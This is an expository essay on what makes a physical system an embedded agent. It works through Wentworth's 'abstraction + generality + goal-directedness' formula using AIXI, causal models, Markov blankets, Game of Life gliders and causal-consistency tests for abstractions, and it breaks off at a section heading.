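# How a low-level physical system can be an agent: abstraction, generality and goal-directedness

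## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects actions to reach a goal. People and animals usually count, and so do some computer programs. An embedded agent is also a physical part of the world it acts on and models. Every known agent is embedded. For example, a person deciding whether to cross a road is made of the same kinds of atoms as the road. The standard mathematics of choice leaves out the fact that agents are part of the physical world.

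The researcher John Wentworth has proposed that a physical system is an embedded agent if a simplified description of it is goal-directed and keeps working across many different environments. This proposal is a single informal sentence, so it can determine whether a particular system is an agent only if its terms can be made precise enough.

### Agents outside the world and inside it

The textbook picture of a decision has a set of actions $A$ and a function $f$ that gives the reward for each of them. The agent takes the action with the highest reward:

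$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

This requires a function that is fully defined before the agent chooses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why that is odd. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about himself, because he isn't in it.

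Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that environment, so there is no separate function that takes her action as input and returns an outcome. It is also unclear what "the best of her options" means when only one of them will ever happen. She is smaller than her world and cannot store a complete model of it. She is also made of parts, which can change or work against each other.

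The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learner. At step $k$ of a process that ends at step $m$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The AIXI formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. The formula includes only programs that would output the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when given the actions $a$. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of its length $\ell(q)$, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way.

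The actions enter every candidate world as input from outside. No candidate world can contain AIXI, since every $q$ is a computable program and AIXI is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which its actions depend on what it observes.

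Like AIXI, standard model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy through trial and reward, treats the policy as separate from the world (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, proposes an agent that instead predicts its own actions along with everything else it perceives.

Demski and Garrabrant sort what is unclear about Emmy into four problem areas, and warn that these are entangled:

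- Decision theory: how to compare actions when the choice is itself a fact about the environment.
- Embedded world-models: how to model a world with a model that has to fit inside it.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can build a more intelligent successor, or improve itself, without losing its goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how to keep an agent's own parts from pursuing goals that conflict with those of the whole.

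All four assume that Emmy exists, without explaining what makes one region of the world Emmy and the region next to it a chair. Wentworth's sentence addresses that question.

### The sentence and its three parts

The sentence is the last of four bullets in Wentworth's comment on Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He wrote "embedded agency = abstraction + generality + goal-directedness" and explained that an embedded agent is, "roughly speaking", "a low-level system which abstracts into a goal-directed system". He added that this goal-directed system "can operate across a wide range of environments requiring different behaviors".

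That is the full remark. Shimi's reply agreed specifically with two of the other bullets, and the rest of the thread was about self-reference, so nobody there examined the formula. It would be unfair to read the remark as a finished definition, but the everyday meaning of each of its terms is clear enough to start from.

Abstraction means discarding information about a system while still answering a chosen class of questions about it reliably. A railway timetable leaves out the drivers, the signals and the steel. A passenger can still use it to work out when the 8:15 arrives and which connection she would miss if that train did not run, but not whether the seats are comfortable. Any description of a physical system as an agent will likewise be good for some questions and useless for others.

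Goal-directedness is the degree to which an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it serves some utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes nearer the goal. For example, a man whose neighbour leaves the house at eight every weekday can assume that she wants to be at her desk by nine, and predict where she will be at ten past nine without knowing anything about her muscles. The assumption has to help with prediction because, as Shimi notes, every system maximises some utility function, including systems nobody would call goal-directed. A stone on a beach maximises the function that gives 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else, but an observer learns nothing new about the stone from this.

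Generality means reaching the goal across many environments that require different behaviour. The classic illustration comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quoted in WIST (2012). Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and Romeo moves straight towards Juliet, if nothing is in the way. A card placed in front of the magnet stops the filings, which stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo would climb a wall or find a way round it. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes the lines just before, where James makes the same point with bubbles that rise through water and get stuck under an upturned jar, although moving down a little towards the rim would free them.

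We can test whether all three parts are necessary by removing each in turn and seeing whether what remains still looks like an embedded agent.

AIXI is an example of goal-directedness and generality without abstraction. It has a goal and does reasonably well in every computable environment, but it does not describe any low-level system in its world. Alexei is in the same position relative to his game. He is an agent, but he acts on the game's world from outside it, and nothing in the game's code abstracts into him.

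The filings are a physical system that lacks generality. On an open table, the assumption that they "aim" at the magnet predicts where they end up. It would predict equally well on a thousand other open tables, but that doesn't show generality, because all of them call for the same movement. Placing a card between the filings and the magnet is enough to make the prediction fail.

Goal-directedness is harder to remove, because generality as defined above already contains a goal. Without a goal, a system can still behave in varied ways. The transistors in a pocket calculator abstract cleanly into arithmetic, and the calculator gives a different output for each of millions of different sums. Assuming that its goal is to give correct answers adds no predictions beyond those we can already make from the rules of arithmetic. If the 7 key sticks, the calculator does not look for another way to get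 the answer, such as using 6 + 1 in place of 7.

The three parts of Wentworth's formula are therefore not independent, although it joins them with plus signs. Generality presupposes a goal, and evidence of goal-directedness from a single environment is weak, since Romeo and the filings behave alike when nothing is in their way. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, interprets agency as goal-directedness and lists eight dimensions of it, including the range of options a system has, how much its actions influence the world, and how robustly it adapts when the environment changes. Wentworth's generality is roughly the last of these, which makes it an aspect of goal-directedness rather than a separate component. Abstraction is not on the list, although the paper notes that agency is relative to the variables in the model. Abstraction is the most distinctive part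 of Wentworth's formula, and he had already argued that most problems of embedded agency reduce to it.

### Causal models in one small example

Wentworth uses "abstracts into" literally, for a relation between two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, for how it depends on its direct causes. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls the graph acyclic if no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Such a graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

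*Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, explains the rest with the example of a garden. The example has two variables, the sprinkler $S$ and the grass $G$, and one arrow, from $S$ to $G$. A timer runs the sprinkler on 30% of days. The grass is certain to be green if the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of being green if the sprinkler is off.

A query is a question put to the model, and there are two kinds. One kind is about observation, such as how likely the sprinkler is to be on given that the grass is green. The grass is green with probability $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, so the answer is $0.3 / 0.51$, or about 59%.

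The other sort concerns intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and letting the rest of the system respond. Suppose somebody paints the grass green, written $do(G = \text{green})$. The paint overrides the grass's normal mechanism but does not affect the sprinkler's, so the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 30%. Seeing grass that was green without paint would change that probability.

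Nobody could have worked this out from the probabilities of the combinations of $S$ and $G$ alone, because a model with the arrow reversed can fit them just as well. In that model, painting the grass would change the sprinkler. Hammond and colleagues make this point to explain why causal graphs are necessary, but it also applies to agents. A description of a system as an agent can match every record of what the system has done and still be wrong about what it would do if someone interfered.

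If Mr Jones replaces the timer and looks out of the window before deciding whether to water, the sprinkler becomes a decision variable and its mechanism is his policy. It rains on 30% of days, and the grass is green if it rains or if the sprinkler is on. His utility is 1 if the grass is green and 0 otherwise. His expected utility is 0.3 if he never waters and 1 if he waters whenever it is dry. It is also 1 if he waters every day, because the grass is green on rainy days either way and his utility doesn't depend on how much water he uses. His goal therefore rules out some policies, such as never watering, but leaves more than one optimal policy.

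A rain sensor wired to the valve could water the lawn on the same days as Mr Jones. Telling them apart requires an intervention on a mechanism, such as replacing the lawn with a variety of grass that stays green without water. The sensor would still open the valve on dry days, but Mr Jones could stop watering once he knew about the new grass. MacDermott and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent.

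### Where the agent comes from

Mr Jones turns on the sprinkler *because* the grass will be green. Taken literally, this means that the future state of the grass causes him to turn on the sprinkler now. MacDermott and colleagues use the term "backwards causality" loosely, to mean that consequences drive behaviour.

At the lowest level, physics has no such arrow. Wentworth wrote in the same 2020 thread that "the universe itself is just one big causal DAG". The state of the particles at one moment affects their state at the next, nothing loops back, and no variable is labelled "goal". About ten months before that comment, Wentworth (2020) had posed this as the reductive agency problem in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*: "how are agenty systems built out of non-agenty pieces?"

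He came to it partly from biology. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalls that biologists always describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But a bacterium is made entirely of chemicals, so either the biologists are speaking loosely or there is some exact sense in which its chemistry amounts to a decision.

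Philosophers have a related problem. Wallace, in *Agency*, discusses the standard theory, on which an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way, and the agent contributes nothing beyond those states. This conflicts with common sense and raises the question "Where did the agent go?" That puzzle starts at a higher level than Wentworth's because it takes mental states as given. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, still write of an "unbridgeable gap" between mechanical events and the acts of agents. They want a theory that can support moral responsibility, which is more than Wentworth asks for, so an answer to his question might not answer theirs.

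A theory of physical agents has to do more than place the agent somewhere in the physics. Wyeth and Hutter describe a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. They grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Someone with a full description of the tape would still not know which bits are the agent, or why those bits are the agent and others are not.

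Wentworth considers two answers to the reductive agency problem. The obvious one is that it can't be solved, because adding arrows to an ordinary causal graph never produces an agent. The less obvious one is that a model without agents may *abstract into* a model with them. The low-level model is a detailed description in which no part is labelled "agent" or "goal". The high-level model is computed from it and has fewer variables. It is a good abstraction if a person can answer some queries about the low-level system, which must include queries about interventions, by translating them into queries about the high-level model. The agent, and the apparent loop from consequence back to action, then belong only to the high-level model, just as pressure belongs to a tyre and not to any of its molecules.

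Calling a physical system an agent is more than a redescription because the high-level model must correctly predict the effects of interventions. If the model contains a Mr Jones who cares about green grass, then some physical change to the soil and roots should make the body in the garden stop turning the tap. If the body keeps turning it after that change, the description was wrong. Anyone can say that a stone on the beach "wants" to lie still, but this adds no predictions to those of ordinary mechanics.

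At the time, Wentworth had only one example of the idea. It has a hidden quantity, many measurements of it with small errors, and a detector that lights up if any measurement is an outlier. The detector never lights unless someone sets a measurement by hand, in which case it usually does. An ordinary graph can therefore behave as if one of its parts responded to changes in the model itself, which is a step towards modelling Mr Jones and his new grass. But nothing in the example acts on anything, and Wentworth says it "still isn't a full agenty model". He wanted a general theory of which low-level models abstract into which models with agents, and for which queries.

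### The order of the tests

Deciding whether a physical system is an embedded agent in this sense takes six steps. The steps combine separate works, some written for other purposes, and no single author has proposed the whole procedure. *Discovering Agents* comes closest. It gives an algorithm for detecting agents from data, based roughly on the principle that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The algorithm has to start with a set of variables, which are easy to supply for a garden with a sprinkler, but choosing them for a bacterium is a large part of the work.

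1. Choose the low-level variables and draw the boundary, that is, divide them into agent and surroundings.
2. Test the abstraction: intervene on the low-level system and check whether the high-level model gives the right answers.
3. Find the agent in the high-level model: look for a decision variable whose policy changes when the consequences of the decision change.
4. Measure goal-directedness: see how much of the behaviour one can predict by assuming a utility function.
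5. Vary the environment, so that reaching the goal takes different behaviour.
6. Look for a world model, a structure inside the system from which one can predict the effects of its actions, and check how far that model covers the system itself.

The order matters because if an early step fails, the later steps have nothing to work on. An investigator can't usefully fit a utility function to a decision variable that doesn't exist. A negative result at the third step may mean only that the investigator chose the wrong variables at the first and needs to go back. MacDermott and colleagues observe that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model in which the sprinkler is his only decision, though he may still be free to walk around his garden.

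The sixth step, self-knowledge, isn't in Wentworth's sentence. It comes from Demski and Garrabrant, who treat the ability to reason about oneself as one of four marks of an embedded agent. The other three are being smaller than the environment, being made of similar parts, and having no well-defined input and output channels. A system could conceivably pass the first five steps and fail the sixth, in which case it would be an embedded agent by Wentworth's account but not by Demski and Garrabrant's.

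## Choosing the low-level variables and the agent's boundary

The procedure starts with a list of variables and a decision about which of them belong to the candidate agent. That decision can be difficult even for Mr Jones, although most people would draw the boundary at his skin. The difficulties are easier to see in a world whose physics can be stated in three lines, where even an object that everybody can see has no fixed set of parts.

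### A glider has no cells of its own

John Conway's Game of Life is an unlimited grid of square cells, each of them live or dead. All the cells update together, in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

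The low-level variables are easy to choose here. There is one for each cell at each step, and its direct causes are the same cell and its eight neighbours one step earlier.

The glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves across the grid. With # for a live cell, it goes through these stages:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
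# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At step 0 the top cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell under the middle of the bottom row has three, so it comes alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and to the right. Only one of the five cells live at step 4 was also live at step 0, and at step 8 none of the original five is live.

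*The Observer* compares the glider with two patterns that stay where they are. The block is a square of four live cells that never changes. The blinker is a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical, always on the same few cells. You can define a block or a blinker by listing its cells, but a glider keeps moving onto new cells, so the list would never end.

LocalCharts describes the naive solution of splitting the whole grid into two interacting parts, and raises the question of how it fails. If we draw a fixed box around the nine cells that hold the glider at step 0, one live cell is outside the box at step 1, and the box is empty at step 8. A bigger box only delays this. The boundary has to move with the pattern, so whether a given cell belongs to the glider depends on the cells' states.

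In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) defines the glider as a three-by-three pattern, with at least one live cell, that reappears every four steps shifted one cell diagonally. There are only 512 ways to fill nine cells, so he checked them all. Sixteen qualify, and they are the rotations and mirror images of two basic shapes (steps 0 and 1 in the diagram).

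Beer then argues that the glider includes the dead cells around its live ones, because they help keep the pattern going. The live cells turn into the next stage only if the cells around them are dead. This makes 22 cells, five live and seventeen dead, with the dead ones as a kind of skin. The reasoning comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that carry on those processes. Beer had first analyzed the glider this way in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004).

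Another 24 cells surround the 22. Beer tried all 16,777,216 ways of filling them, and over 99.5% destroy the glider at the next step, whichever basic shape it has. In the rest a glider survives, sometimes heading in a new direction. This boundary is therefore more than a convenient outline, because the cells immediately outside it usually determine whether there will still be a glider.

Some choice remains even when the physics is completely known. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul mapped the glider as a network of 352 local processes, most of which help to bring about others. The remaining 32 do not, and they treat these as waste that the glider sheds as it moves. They found that the cells on which the glider's survival depends differ from one transition to the next and include cells in its surroundings.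 They also point out that they count a glider as gone after any disruption. Allowing it to re-form immediately afterwards would change the boundary between survival and destruction.

### Markov blankets

Beer could list the sixteen patterns because he knew the rule and what he was looking for. Nobody knows this much about a bacterium. A more general tool is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning with probabilities.

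The tool rests on conditional independence. Two sets of variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given a third set $B$ if, for somebody who already knows $B$, learning $Y$ makes no difference to the probabilities of $X$:

$$P(X \mid B, Y) = P(X \mid B)$$

The Markov blanket of $X$ is the smallest set $B$ that shields $X$ in this way from all the other variables in the model. In an acyclic graph it is

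$$\mathrm{mb}(X) = \mathrm{pa}(X) \cup \mathrm{ch}(X) \cup \mathrm{copa}(X)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(X)$ are the direct causes of $X$ (its "parents"), $\mathrm{ch}(X)$ its direct effects (its "children"), and $\mathrm{copa}(X)$ the other direct causes of those effects.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A cat or a burglar can cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" is the cat, the burglar, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it is a rival explanation for the alarm, so someone who hears the alarm and then learns that there was no surge should be surer that something moved. A neighbour's phone call about the alarm is outside the blanket because it adds no information about movement for someone who already knows that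 the alarm went off.

Statisticians use a blanket this way to find which variables they can ignore. The neuroscientist Karl Friston used it more ambitiously, as the boundary between an organism and its world. This is part of his free energy principle, according to which every self-organising system has to keep its free energy low. Free energy is roughly a measure of how surprising the system's sensory states are. In 2013 he simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affect one another only at short range. He took the eight most densely coupled particles as the inside and used the formula to find their blanket. The blanket particles with causes outside were the "sensory" states and the others were the "active" states. On a plot of the soup, the blanket looks like a membrane around the eight.

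Bruineberg and colleagues find the membrane unsurprising, because in a dense soup with short-range forces the particles that affect the inside must be the ones next to it. They add that Friston traced only the electrochemical forces, although the simulation also had Newtonian ones, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have changed the result.

To apply the formula to the Game of Life, someone first has to choose a set of variables, a graph of their dependencies and $X$. If $X$ is a single cell at a single step, it has nine parents one step earlier and nine children one step later, and those children have 24 other parents, so the blanket contains 42 variables. (Because the rule is deterministic, knowing the nine parents would be enough to determine $X$.) But the blanket has the same structure for a cell in the middle of a glider as for one in empty space,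 because the arrows of the graph are the same everywhere. Someone therefore has to identify a glider by other means before using the formula to compute its blanket.

### The objection that blankets are everywhere

If every set of variables has a Markov blanket, then having one doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Some of Friston's followers accept that every system with a blanket is an agent. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Kirchhoff and others that counts any such system as a "rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated)" agent. Other researchers have applied the framework to the Earth's climate and to chemical reactions that enzymes speed up.

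A defender can add the condition that the system inside the blanket must also minimise free energy. This doesn't exclude much, since one can analyse a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, as minimising free energy.

Blankets can also put the boundary in the wrong place. For example, when a doctor taps a patient below the knee with a hammer, the leg kicks. Either the hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate the spinal neurons that trigger the kick. If we treat the brain's command as the inside, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, so the formula includes the doctor's hammer in the patient's blanket.

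Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate the objection that the model is too crude, but they think adding detail makes the problem worse, because the boundary moves although nothing about the patient has changed. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If the model includes those variables, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket. A still more detailed model can always include a cause nearer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The available data also limit the choice of variables. For example, a brain scan that measures blocks of tissue has no variable for the firing of a single neuron.

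"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" concludes that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. "Pearl blankets" are features of a model, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. The mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction between blankets as mere tools and blankets as real boundaries, but see it as a continuum. That seems right about how scientists treat models in general, but it doesn't help with the abundance of blankets. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets would not serve their proponents' purposes even if everyone accepted them. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle does not pick out any variables, at either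 the detailed or the summary level. Friston and colleagues have added assumptions to make their blankets consistent with Pearl's, and another group has proposed a "causal blanket" meant to avoid assuming a steady state. Neither of these technical repairs specifies which variables to start from.

The objection succeeds against anyone who infers agency from a blanket. It is weaker against a procedure with five more steps, where the boundary only has to identify a candidate and the governor can still fail a later step. The dependence on the model is a harder problem, because it affects every later step.

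### A boundary where detail stops mattering

Wentworth proposed a different kind of boundary in 2020. He starts from the idea that two things far apart are nearly independent given a summary of each. The plasma inside a star is enormously complicated, but for another star far away almost all that matters is the first star's total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass. Let $A$ be the low-level variables of the candidate agent, $E$ those of everything far away from it, and $f(A)$ a summary of $A$. The condition is then roughly

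$$P(E \mid A) \approx P(E \mid f(A))$$

and there should be a similar summary of $E$ for predicting $A$. Between the two lie many noisy variables, such as air molecules, that wipe out most of the detail in both directions. The high-level model leaves these out.

Wentworth's first example is a laptop that runs a two-line program, which sets $x$ to 12 and prints $5x + 3$. The voltage in each transistor matters inside the machine, but across the room all that matters is the number 63 on the screen. The laptop's output summarizes what is relevant about it to the rest of the world, and its input summarizes what is relevant about the world to it. For an agent, Wentworth calls the outputs actions and the inputs observations. "Far away" needn't mean physically distant, since a sensor in the next building that was good enough to pick up the voltages would count as near.

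An observation in this sense is a fact about the distant environment, not the raw signal that reaches the agent. The signal is noisy, so an agent can be wrong about its own observations.

It also makes the boundary's exact position matter less. The eye, the photoreceptors and the optic nerve all carry much the same information about a distant tree, so a boundary at any of them gives nearly the same high-level model. On the output side, Wentworth puts the boundary around whatever the agent treats as under its control when it plans. The position of this boundary can also vary, since a driver may treat the car as part of herself.

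The glider suits this approach better than it suits the blanket formula. Conway's rule is deterministic but still destroys information. For example, a single live cell in an empty region dies at once and leaves no trace. A glider, however, has effects far away, and what matters for them is its position, its direction and which of its four stages it has reached. This summary is the same whether one draws the boundary around the five live cells, around Beer's 22 or with a wider margin of dead cells.

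The method doesn't single out agents either, since a star also has a very clean boundary of this kind. It also depends on what the investigator counts as far away. But unlike the blanket formula, it gives the investigator a specific thing to look for, which is a small summary that carries almost all of the influence. In the second step, the investigator checks whether that summary also predicts the effects of interventions.

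### What a verdict of agency depends on

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is only one of four choices behind any verdict that a system is an agent. Together these make up what they call a reference frame. They start from an account of agency with four conditions and argue that one has to settle something in advance to apply each of them:

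- An agent is distinct from its surroundings, so somebody has to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or not depending on the activity. In a learning program, the agent may be the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. *Discovering Agents* can tell such cases apart in a causal model, but the answer depends on which variables are in the model.
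- An agent has a goal. Every behaviour fits some goal, and a reward that is always zero fits all of them, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A thermostat stuck at 20° might have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that turns the heating on when it is cold does respond to its input. Whether it adapts depends on whether any change in output counts or only a change in the rule.

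Abel and colleagues call each of these choices arbitrary. They say their argument is purely philosophical, and that they have no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof.

The argument shows that one needs a frame, but not that the verdict changes with the frame, or that the choice is arbitrary in the sense that no choice is better than any other. Abel and colleagues claim only that, in some cases, two plausible sets of variables give different answers about the source of action. Many systems, including people, could still be agents in every plausible frame. For example, the person with Bohr's stick and the person without it are different systems, and both are agents. Abel and colleagues concede that someone might therefore regard the boundary as a different kind of choice, since it settles which system one is asking about, but they think the other three conditions are enough for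 their conclusion.

Agency can depend on the choice of model, much as velocity depends on the frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Neither answer is arbitrary, because the velocity is fixed once the frame is specified. Similarly, whether Mr Jones has any agency once his sprinkler breaks depends on whether the model includes his walks around the garden, and each answer is correct for its own model.

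The comparison with velocity fails in two ways. Physicists have an exact rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, but there is no such rule for agency. Also, all steadily moving frames work equally well for mechanics, whereas a set of variables can be bad. If a causal model predicts that painting the grass will change the sprinkler, and the sprinkler doesn't change, the model is wrong. This second difference makes the choice of frame less arbitrary for agency, because evidence can rule out some frames. Evidence helps less with goals and adaptation, where the choice is partly about how to use a word. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power as a possible criterion. Agency therefore seems to depend on the investigator's choices without being arbitrary, as long as the investigator states those choices and checks whether reasonable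 changes to them would alter the verdict.

### How a bad boundary shows itself

An investigator can test a boundary by changing something on one side of it and watching the other. Suppose she assumes that a man's eyes and ears are his only inputs. If she heats the room while keeping everything he sees and hears the same, and he takes off his jumper in response, she has left out an input, his skin.

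We can also run the same test by changing something inside the system and checking for effects outside. Suppose someone rewrites the laptop's program so that it still prints 63 but does a billion needless calculations first. If the fan starts up and a person across the room can hear it, the laptop has an output that was not in the summary. Wentworth would say that the abstraction is leaking. We can fix this by adding the fan noise to the summary, or by limiting the model to questions for which the noise doesn't matter.

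A boundary that is too wide is harder to notice, because it leaves out nothing that the predictions need. Suppose someone treats a glider and a block a thousand cells behind it as one candidate agent. Her predictions will all be correct, but removing the block would not change what the glider does. This suggests that the glider and the block are two candidates and should be tested separately.

A boundary that is correct at first can also become wrong later. The fixed box around the glider is correct at step 0 but empty at step 8, because the glider has moved two cells down and two to the right. Anyone who identified the glider with the box would mistakenly report that it had died.

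## Testing whether a high-level description is a valid abstraction

Once an investigator has low-level variables and a boundary, they can propose a high-level model. Wentworth's informal standard allows the model to discard information as long as it still answers the chosen queries reliably. His examples in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* include a gas and a logic gate. A litre of gas has roughly $10^{22}$ particles, but someone who knows only the number of particles, their average energy and the container's volume can predict the pressure very precisely. A NAND gate is a small circuit of transistors that outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The high-level model replaces the circuit's voltages with zeros and ones, so 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as 0. Noise in the wires occasionally produces the wrong output. Wentworth thinks most interesting abstractions are inexact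 like this, and that the exact ones in mathematics and computer science are unusual.

For agents, the queries have to include interventions, because an agent chooses by working out what would follow from each action, including the ones it won't take. Wentworth therefore wants "what if" questions about the high-level model to correspond to "what if" questions about the low-level system. His post doesn't define this correspondence, but a formal definition already existed.

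### Two routes to the same answer

The definition comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017). Each of the two causal models has a list of allowed interventions. For example, if someone in a room with two light bulbs can unscrew a bulb but can't reach the switch, her list includes "turn bulb 1 off" but not "turn bulb 1 on".

Two maps connect the models:

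- $\tau$ takes each low-level state to a high-level state. For a gas, it takes the motions of all the particles to a temperature and a pressure.
- $\omega$ takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. It might take a long list of changes to the particles' speeds to "set the temperature to 300 kelvin".

Let $X$ be the low-level variables and $Y$ the high-level ones. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention $i$,

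$$P^{\,i}_{\tau(X)} = P^{\,do(\omega(i))}_{Y}$$

The left side means changing the particles, letting them respond, and then abstracting by computing the temperature and pressure. The right side means abstracting first, by translating the change into a high-level intervention, and then using the high-level model to predict what would follow. The two sides have to give the same probabilities.

$\omega$ must also meet two conditions. First, at least one low-level intervention must translate to each high-level intervention, or the high-level model would describe changes that nobody can carry out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve order: if one low-level intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation. Without this second condition, leaving the low-level system alone can count as an intervention in the high-level model, as it does in one of Rubenstein and colleagues'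 examples.

Averages sometimes pass the test. Suppose two taps fill two tanks. The first tap sends three quarters of its water to tank A and the rest to tank B, and the second splits its water evenly. The average flow from the taps determines the average amount of water in the tanks, because a litre from either tap adds a litre to the total. If the second tap leaks half its water, the same average flow can produce different average amounts, depending on which tap the water came from. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in linear models, an average passes if every cause has the same total influence on the effects.

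They also prove a result that bears on the apparent loop from consequence back to action. A low-level model that only ever runs forwards in time can transform exactly into a high-level model with a loop. Take two quantities that start anywhere and follow the rules

$$x_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,x_t$$

Both $x$ and $y$ settle at 2. A high-level model of the settled values has the equations $x = 1 + 0.5y$ and $y = 1 + 0.5x$, so each quantity is a cause of the other. If $x is held at 4, $y$ settles at 3, as the looped model predicts. The model is valid only if the process settles and interventions hold a quantity fixed the whole time. This example, which contains no agent, shows that physics without causal loops can have a correct high-level description with a loop.

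Describing a glider by its position, direction and stage is a valid abstraction only for a limited set of interventions. If someone moves the whole pattern ten cells to the left in an otherwise empty grid, the high-level model correctly predicts where the glider will be four steps later. But bringing a single cell next to the glider to life doesn't correspond to any high-level intervention, even though it may well destroy the glider.

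### A failure with numbers

Total cholesterol is a real example of a high-level variable that fails as a valid abstraction. Doctors once treated it as an important cause of heart disease, and researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. A higher total increased heart disease in some of these experiments and reduced it in others. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. According to the consensus Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective.

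To put numbers on this, suppose that the risk of heart disease follows the formula

$$\text{risk} = 2 \cdot \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$$

This formula is invented and has no medical basis. Two diets then give:

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Diet B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

A high-level model with only total cholesterol and risk represents both diets as the same intervention, "set total cholesterol to 200". It can predict only one risk for that intervention, but the true risk is 250 for one diet and 100 for the other. The intervention therefore has no definite effect on risk, and more data about totals cannot fix this.

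The post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* explains the 2017 definition informally. It calls a variable good if its effect is the same however one sets it at the low level. The same variable can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Total cholesterol would be fine for a disease that depended only on the total. It would also be fine for heart disease if every available diet kept LDL at three times HDL, because the risk would then always be 1.25 times the total. It would no longer be fine for heart disease if a drug could raise HDL alone.

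Variables that describe a mind can fail in the same way. Suppose a model of Mr Jones has the variable "believes it will rain", which is true whether he has seen dark clouds or heard a forecast of rain on the radio. If he skips the watering only when he has seen the clouds, then making him believe it will rain has no definite effect on the sprinkler. The model needs a finer variable, perhaps for how sure he is.

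### Models that pass too easily

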